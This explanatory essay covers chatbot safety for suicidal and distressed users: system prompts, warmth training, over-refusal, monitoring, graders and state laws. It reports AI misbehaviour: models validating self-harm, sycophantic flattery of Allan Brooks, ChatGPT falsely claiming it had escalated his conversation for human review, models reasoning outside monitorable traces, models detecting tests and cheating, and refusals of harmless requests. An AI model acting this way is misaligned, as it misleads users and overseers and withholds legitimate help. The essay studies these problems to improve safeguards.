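In Anthropic's September tests, Fable 5.1 performed better with the prompt. The share of harmless replies to single harmful requests rose from 94.67% (± 0.73) over the API to 99.53% (± 0.08) on claude.ai. The share of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm in which the model behaved appropriately throughout rose from 60% (± 14) to 94% (± 7). Anthropic ran these tests without the safeguards it adds in production, such as real-time monitoring, so the improvement came from the prompt.

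Errors of ± 14 and ± 7 points are what a test of about 50 independent conversations would produce. That is too few to rank similar models, but the gap between 60% and 94% is far too large to be chance. Other Claude models show the same pattern on these conversations. The first two rows come from Anthropic's June report and the rest from September:

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
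| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63% (± 10) | 90% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% (± 9) | 90% (± 9) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

All of the newer models scored higher than Sonnet 4.6 with a prompt, but none did without one. The app's gains over this period seem to have come from better prompts, or from models that follow prompts better, rather than from models becoming more inclined to handle these conversations well on their own. Anthropic revises its tests between reports, so small differences between June and September mean little, as does the drop from the 86% that Opus 4.5 scored in 2025.

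These scores may also overstate how well the prompt works in real conversations. During testing, Anthropic's reviewers find a weakness, the company adds an instruction about it, and similar tests then measure the result. Real users will raise situations that nobody wrote an instruction for, which may be one reason Transluce didn't find consumer apps generally safer than the API.

A prompt doesn't always help, either. On multi-turn child-safety conversations in June, Sonnet 4.6 scored 92% (± 3) over the API and 85% (± 4) on claude.ai. Anthropic doesn't explain the drop. The prompt may also lose influence in very long conversations, as the instructions apparently did in Kalinich and colleagues' therapy transcripts.

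### Where instructions work less well

Anthropic's June changes to the prompt reduced two of the behaviours they targeted: suggesting substitutes for self-harm and giving users diagnoses they had not mentioned. The changes had less effect on the model's tendency to validate self-harm as an effective way of coping, which Anthropic concluded it might need to address in training. Mythos 5.1 still did this in September, and the company added an instruction not to describe self-harm as effective even when the user does, which helped only partially.

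Anthropic doesn't say why this behaviour is harder to change. One likely reason is that a model can more easily follow an instruction to leave out a particular kind of content, such as a dose, than one about how to express sympathy. A user who says that cutting brings relief may be telling the truth, and counsellors often acknowledge such feelings. The model has to acknowledge the relief without seeming to recommend cutting, and the wording of the two responses may differ only slightly.

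Developers who use the API may not include these instructions. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards where users may be in distress but doesn't supply its own prompt by default. A company that builds a homework helper may not expect a student to mention suicide, and might never test for it. Unless the company adds its own protections, the API scores are the better guide to how the model would respond to that student. A companion app's developer might add instructions that work against safety, such as asking the model to be as warm and supportive as possible.

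### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effects of making a model friendlier. They took 1,617 real chatbot conversations and had a model rewrite each of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style, with more empathy and validation but the same content. They trained five models, including GPT-4o and several openly available ones, on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions about facts, conspiracy theories and medicine.

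On plain questions, errors rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, less than the 10 to 30 given in the paper's summary. The rise was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference.

To check whether any retraining would have had the same effect, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. On tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the warm models did about as well as the originals in nine of ten comparisons. Warmth therefore seems to have made the models less likely to contradict people, rather than less knowledgeable.

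The warm models still refused plainly harmful requests about as often as the originals, which is evidence against the idea that warmth simply breaks a model's safeguards. But models rarely give considerate reasons for helping with plainly harmful requests. Those reasons usually depend on a claim the model should doubt, for example that the user knows their tolerance, that nothing will change their mind, or that their family will be better off. A model that hesitates to correct sad people may accept such a claim and help because of it. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test such requests, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

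Instructions can have a similar effect. In a 2025 preprint of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, two of the models received a system prompt with instructions to be warm. Their errors rose less, and less consistently, than after training. But when users stated false beliefs, errors rose by as much as 12 points in one model and 14 in the other.

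Commercial developers may be able to avoid this trade-off, since they can reward warmth and accuracy together. Opus 4.5 was the warmest model in Nicholls and colleagues' study and among the safest. But Anthropic had reduced pushback in Opus 4.5, and thought the model's poor recovery from sycophantic conversations reflected a trade-off with friendliness.

### What caution costs

Over-refusal is the easiest drawback to measure. The claude.ai prompt raised Fable 5.1's refusal rate on harmless single requests from 0% to 0.34% (± 0.06). On harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, the rate rose from 0% to 0.45% (± 0.34), and on disordered eating it stayed at 0%. Sonnet 5 had the highest overall rate on claude.ai in the September report, at 1.54% (± 0.10).

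These rates are low, but harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. By Anthropic's figures, Fable 5.1's prompt prevents about 49 harmful replies per 1,000 harmful requests and causes about 3 extra refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. If there are more than about 14 harmless requests for every harmful one, the extra refusals outnumber the harmful replies prevented. The prompt may still be worth having, because one dangerous answer to a suicidal person can do much more damage than a refusal that makes a student use a search engine instead.

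A model can withdraw from someone while still answering them, and refusal rates don't measure this. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients in conversation with an openly available model, OLMo-2-32b. Each of a client's seven messages disclosed one risk factor for suicide, such as hopelessness or a past attempt. The participants then recorded whether each reply acknowledged the risk, showed empathy, suggested support and invited the client to keep talking about it.

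The model nearly always showed empathy and suggested that the client contact someone, but only 14% of its replies invited the client to continue. Invitations also became rarer as clients disclosed more. For a message about past self-injury, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5% at the start of a conversation to 0.8% by the seventh message. Judd and colleagues warn that clients who aren't invited to continue may feel stigmatized or abandoned and become less likely to seek help. They note that asking about suicide in clinical settings does not cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them.

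The study covers one model, which was already less capable than the leading ones in 2025, and it didn't measure how the replies affected anyone. But the concern extends beyond that model. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for a workshop of AI companies, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal crises, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) argue that cutting off a person in crisis may itself harm them. They also point out that a person can move towards crisis and back to stability within a single conversation, so a model that withdraws at the worst moment may miss the point when the person would accept help.

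Developers have reason not to reward every invitation to keep talking, since a model that always asks for one more message could keep a lonely person away from everyone else. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to encourage relationships with other people, and Anthropic welcomed a change in Mythos 5.1, which less often promised to be always available or offered itself as a confidant when users discussed eating disorders. But a model can ask what happened today without promising to be there every night. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than its predecessor to ask users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts, which is closer to what Judd and colleagues want.

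The response protocol that Goel and colleagues tested reduced both risky replies and refusals, so developers also don't have to accept more refusals to get safer replies. A rule against giving doses could likewise include guidance on what to say instead, so that the model declines to name an amount and asks why the person wants to know.

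## Monitoring conversations and intervening

Training and system prompts don't prevent every harmful reply, so companies also run monitors, which are programs that examine conversations and can trigger a warning, block a reply or call in a human reviewer. Some monitors are small classifiers, while others are large models that check a transcript against written rules. Both kinds have difficulty detecting harmful help that a model justifies as considerate, because most of the reply may be good advice and only one sentence harmful.

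### What a monitor can examine

The monitors that need the least computing read one message at a time. A monitor that reads the model's replies can catch a drug dose, however gently the model introduces it, if its developers built it to look for doses and not for a hostile tone. It will miss a reply that is dangerous only because of something the user said earlier. In the invented party conversation, the reply that ignored the user's daily medicine would look like small talk to it. According to Courthouse News, Adam Raine's parents allege a more serious miss, in which OpenAI's moderation tool gave the last image he sent a self-harm risk score of 0%.

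Some monitors read only the user's messages, so they can detect a person in danger but not a harmful reply. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier of this kind in the mental-health chatbot Ash. One user had explained to Ash a private code for self-harm and how close they were to it. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier didn't flag the danger, but the chatbot, which had the explanation, recognised it and gave crisis resources.

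A monitor that reads the whole conversation would have had that explanation too. It could also detect that the model has just answered a question it refused eleven turns earlier, which is suspicious even if the answer sounds kind. But rereading everything takes more computing power, and Kalinich and colleagues found that models get worse at spotting suicidal statements as transcripts get longer. The monitor also reads the user's reasons for wanting help, which may influence its verdict as much as they influenced the chatbot's answer. A developer could test for this by deleting the reasons from the transcript and checking whether the verdict changes.

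Even a monitor that reads a whole conversation may miss warning signs from an earlier one. Someone might write on Monday that they want to die and on Thursday, in a new chat, ask for help with a loving letter to their parents. The request and the warm reply look harmless unless the monitor has some record of Monday's chat.

The reasoning trace can contain a justification that the reply leaves out. If the model writes there that the user will take the drug anyway, a monitor can stop the answer before it reaches the user. The trace may also show whether the model missed the danger or recognised it and justified helping despite it. But a trace doesn't always show what produced the answer, and models can now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this unwritten reasoning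 than earlier Claude models. He also cites OpenAI's finding that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Translating internal activity into text

A monitor can also examine a model's activations. Yong and Bach used them to estimate how harmful a model perceived a request to be. Their method scores one property chosen in advance. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method that turns activations into ordinary language. The autoencoder compresses activations into text and then tries to rebuild the activations from that text.

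On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, announced that it had shifted from trying to fully explain neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. One reason is concern that monitors reading only a model's replies and written reasoning will catch fewer problems in future. According to Lindsey, this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Translating activations into text is one way to build such a monitor.

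For a considerate but harmful reply, this kind of monitor would be most useful when the model detects a danger that its reply never mentions. For example, the translated text might describe the user as set on a risky combination of drugs while the reply talks only about pacing the evening. If the model fails to detect the risk, its activations may contain nothing for the monitor to find. The model may also represent its answer as kind and helpful, so a monitor that looks for signs of deception could let it through. Lindsey motivates this work with cyberattacks and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, which are quite different from misplaced kindness.

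### Hotline numbers and partial help

Transluce found that safe and harmful behaviour increasingly appear in the same reply, which can mislead a grader that adds up good features. Suppose a grader gives one point each for expressing concern, discouraging the act, providing a hotline number and withholding operational detail. A reply that does the first three and then gives a dangerous dose scores three, while a curt refusal scores one. A language model grading without a points system may also rate the dangerous reply higher, because hotline numbers are so common in safe replies.

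The remedy is to score partial assistance as harmful. The grader fails a reply if any part of it makes serious injury easier or more likely. Expressions of concern and hotline numbers count only when comparing replies that have passed. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, a grader that treated partial compliance as refusal would have missed about a fifth of the replies that helped.

Strict grading can also mark replies as failures when a harm-reduction worker would approve of them, as may have happened in Anthropic's tests on illegal drugs. Graders therefore need a rule about which details count as harmful, written with people who know the field. It also helps to report how often replies contain harmful detail separately from how often they direct people to support, because a combined score can rise when the model adds more hotline numbers but gives just as much dosing information.

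### OpenAI's safety summaries

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced safety summaries, short factual notes that carry context about a serious risk from earlier conversations into later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes them. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not to personalise ChatGPT in general. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how long ChatGPT should consider it.

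OpenAI tested the changes on difficult invented scenarios in which the risk became clear over time. When the warning signs were spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI had also retrained the model to make better use of context within a single conversation. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others.

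These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30%, which would leave a 70% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, which would leave 10%. OpenAI also doesn't say how many failures involved dangerous help and how many involved, for example, not suggesting that the user seek support.

In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more, because a mistake in a summary can affect later conversations that the user thinks are unrelated. If a summary attributes a fictional character's despair to the novelist writing the character, the novelist could get oddly cautious answers for as long as the summary is kept. OpenAI found no sign of a general problem of this kind, and users had no meaningful preference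 between everyday replies written with and without summaries.

So far the work covers only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI mentions biology and cybersecurity as possible extensions but not drugs or eating disorders, where models often justify harmful detail as harm reduction. A user like Sam Nelson, who asked about drugs for 18 months without expressing a wish to die, might never have prompted a summary.

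### Anthropic's crisis banner

Anthropic runs a classifier on claude.ai that scans active conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and for fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When it finds either, a banner offers the user a chat with a trained professional, a helpline to call or resources for their country. Anthropic gets these from ThroughLine, a company that maintains a verified network of helplines and services in more than 170 countries.

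Including fiction is sensible because people often use stories to talk about their own distress. It also means many people who see the banner will be writers, but this does little harm, since the banner doesn't accuse anyone or stop the conversation.

The banner doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so a user can see it even when the model has missed the danger or rationalized helping. But it only adds information, such as a phone number, and doesn't remove harmful details Claude has already given. When Anthropic described the classifier in 2025, it published no error rates for it.

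Stanford researchers who studied the chat logs of 19 users found that many went through repeated crises while messaging a chatbot, and concluded that giving out helpline numbers may not be effective. They suggested having crisis responders review flagged chats. The logs came from people whose conversations had gone badly, so they can't show how many others called a helpline and recovered.

### Flags without action

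The Raine lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's systems detected Adam's crisis but did little about it. Tech Policy Press quotes the complaint as saying that they flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The family's *First Amended Complaint* adds that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. PPC Land reported the suit's allegation that no safety protocol ended the conversations or sent him to human help.

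OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and has pointed to the chatbot's more than 100 referrals to help, Bloomberg Law reported. The referrals don't contradict the allegation about the flags, because the chatbot could have recommended help in its replies while the monitoring system took no further step. A hundred unsuccessful referrals would also be a reason to try something else.

About half of the flagged messages scored 50% or lower, and a company that acted on every such score would bother many people who were in no danger. But the number of flags was informative even if most of them were weak. If the complaint's figures are right, flags rose from three a week to 20. A system that judged each message separately would have missed this increase, which a simple weekly count would have revealed.

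Steven Adler's *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) examines a case in which the user himself tried to raise the alarm. With ChatGPT's encouragement, Allan Brooks, a Canadian small-business owner with no history of mental illness, came to believe he had made a mathematical discovery on which the fate of the world depended. The conversation was more than a million words long. Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission and ran some of OpenAI's classifiers on them.

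OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab developed the classifiers together and released them in March 2025. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers marked more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing unwavering agreement with Brooks. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. ChatGPT flattered many people at the time, so it is hard to know how unusual these figures are without the rates for ordinary conversations.

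Adler told Fortune that the signal was disconnected from the rest of the safety loop (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly*). But he ran the classifiers months later, and OpenAI had never committed to using them in ChatGPT. His analysis shows only that OpenAI had tools that could have detected the problem, whereas the Raines allege that it did detect one.

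When Brooks realised he had been misled, he asked ChatGPT to report itself. It told him several times that it had flagged the conversation for human review as a serious incident. Adler confirmed with OpenAI that ChatGPT had no way to do this. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. He explained again and got a general message about chatbots making mistakes. OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress.

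A false promise to report a conversation is especially harmful because it can stop someone from looking for help elsewhere. If a chatbot tells a worried user that a human team is reviewing the case, the user may reasonably wait for that team.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Most evidence on safety comes from invented conversations, partly because companies rarely let researchers examine real ones. Stamatis and colleagues studied 20,000 real conversations with Ash from September and December 2025. Four of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The users had agreed to research use, and the transcripts were stripped of identifying details. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinical psychologists then reviewed the conversations where the model had found either one but Ash's own classifier had not.

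The language model flagged 800 conversations, 456 of which the classifier had already flagged. Psychologists found a real risk in 80 of the other 344, and in 77 of those Ash itself had provided crisis resources. That left three failures, or 0.015% of all the conversations, all involving self-harm without suicidal thoughts.

On two sets of test prompts, Ash's failure rates were much higher. On prompts about suicide and self-harm written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, graders judged 0.4% of Ash's replies harmful, and 10% after a follow-up message claimed the request was for a presentation. On a set of 30 questions about suicide, Ash answered directly 11.27% of the time, compared with 60.17% for GPT-5.2. On two other sets, nearly every reply from every model was safe.

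The 0.015% understates how often Ash fails in risky conversations, because most of the 20,000 conversations involved no risk. If all 456 conversations that the classifier caught involved a real risk, there were 536 risky conversations, and Ash failed in three of them, or 0.56%. That rate is still low, but it is nearly 40 times as high as 0.015%. The language model may also have missed some risky conversations, so Stamatis and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound.

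Failure also means something different in the audit than in the tests. Stamatis and colleagues counted a failure only when someone at risk received no crisis resources, so a reply that gave both a hotline number and a dangerous detail would have counted as a success. Psychologists didn't review the 456 conversations in which the classifier had already shown a banner, so the audit doesn't show what Ash wrote in them. In one of the three failures, Ash calmed a user who wanted to self-harm but gave no number. The user later wrote that the urge had gone away.

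Ash's good test scores partly reflect how rarely it answers directly. The 30 questions included harmless ones about national statistics, which the GPT models always answered directly but Ash answered directly only 5.25% of the time. Ash gave direct answers to the low-risk questions, including one from someone worried about a suicidal friend, about a quarter of the time. This may suit a service for people who are struggling, but it would be over-refusal in a general assistant.

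### Models that suspect a test

Another advantage of real conversations over tests is that the model has no test to detect. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute warns that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 also reports this figure in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

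A model can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic's audit linked test awareness to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reports a quick experiment and calls it very tentative. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut the rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%, but barely affected Fable 5.1.

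None of these results comes from a conversation with a person in distress. If a model treats a simulated conversation as a test, it may behave more safely than usual, which would make published scores too optimistic. It may also treat the suicidal user as fictional and respond less carefully, which would make the scores too pessimistic. A company therefore can't be sure that a model will treat real users as it treated simulated ones, which is a reason to monitor real use as well as test before release.

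### When most alerts are false

Monitoring real use means looking for something rare, and even an accurate monitor then produces mostly false alarms. Let b be the share of conversations that are risky, s the share of risky conversations that the monitor detects, and f the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. The share of alerts that are correct is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose 1 conversation in 1,000 is risky, and a monitor detects 95% of risky conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In 100,000 conversations, it would flag 95 of the 100 risky ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, would be correct.

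The assumed share of risky conversations is realistic. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of users express suicidal intent in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. A monitor with the same error rates would flag about 9 million of 800 million users each week, 8 million of them by mistake. Giving each flagged user's case five minutes of human review would take about 19,000 full-time staff.

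Harmful replies given for considerate reasons are probably even rarer. If they occurred in 1 conversation in 100,000, only about 1 alert in 1,000 would be correct.

Adding a second check helps, as in Ash's classifier, where a fast model flags anything possibly relevant and a slower one then rejects false alerts. If a second check kept 95% of the correct alerts in the example and rejected 90% of the false ones, about 47% of the remaining alerts would be correct. The 47% figure assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic when both are given the same misleading sentence.

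A stricter threshold also reduces false alarms. In the first batch of the audit of Ash, psychologists reviewed a conversation if the language model had flagged it in at least one of four readings, and 231 of the 276 they reviewed contained no risk. The second batch required flags in three of four readings, and the false alarms fell to 33 of 68. The stricter rule may also have excluded some real cases from review.

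How many false alarms a company can accept depends on what it does with an alert. Showing a helpline banner to ten people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes could be traumatic and, for some, dangerous. When the problem is the model's reply and not the user, the company can often do better than either by holding the reply back and having the model write another under stricter instructions. With a false alarm, the user then waits a few more seconds and perhaps gets a slightly worse answer.

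### Privacy and human review

People tell chatbots things they have told nobody else, partly because they believe nobody is reading. If they learn that a stranger may read a conversation about suicide, some will stop mentioning it, and the monitor will lose the evidence it depends on. Safety summaries raise a related worry, since a user who opens a new chat may expect nothing to carry over from earlier ones. OpenAI limits what the summaries contain and how long it keeps them, which partly addresses this worry, but users have to trust the company to follow those limits.

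In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that human reviewers read conversations in which users seem to be planning to harm others, and that it may refer imminent threats to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. This policy is defensible because a police visit can make a suicidal crisis worse, but it doesn't settle what a reviewer should do for someone like Adam Raine. For adults, the best option may be to have a person join the conversation with the user's agreement. This would require many trained staff, and the replies that Brooks received suggest that an ordinary support team can't do it.

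The psychologists who reviewed Ash's conversations agreed 97% of the time on whether a risk was present and how Ash had handled it, but they were mostly checking whether it had provided crisis resources. The clinicians who reviewed GPT-5's replies agreed much less often on whether they were desirable. Deciding whether a caring reply contains too much detail is more like judging desirability, so adding human reviewers won't settle every case.

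### What state laws require

New York and California were among the first US states to regulate companion chatbots, which their laws define broadly as systems that can sustain a personal or social relationship with a user. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm and to refer users who express them to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours in a continuing conversation that they aren't talking to a human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

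California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires chatbot operators to have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm. Operators must also refer users at risk to crisis services and remind users they know are minors to take a break every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

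In December 2025, attorneys general from 42 states wrote to chatbot developers demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Moore, 2026). The letter is not legally binding, but attorneys general can sue under existing consumer-protection laws.

Both state laws focus on suicide and self-harm, so they probably don't cover a chatbot that explains how to space out party drugs. The operator of a general assistant such as ChatGPT may also dispute that it is a companion chatbot, although many people use it as one. New York's duty to detect and refer concerns the user's messages, and an operator could fulfil it by showing a hotline number beside a harmful answer. California's duty to prevent harmful content applies to the reply itself. But from July 2027, operators there must tell the state each year how many crisis referrals they issued, and they don't have to say how many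 of those referrals came with dangerous help.
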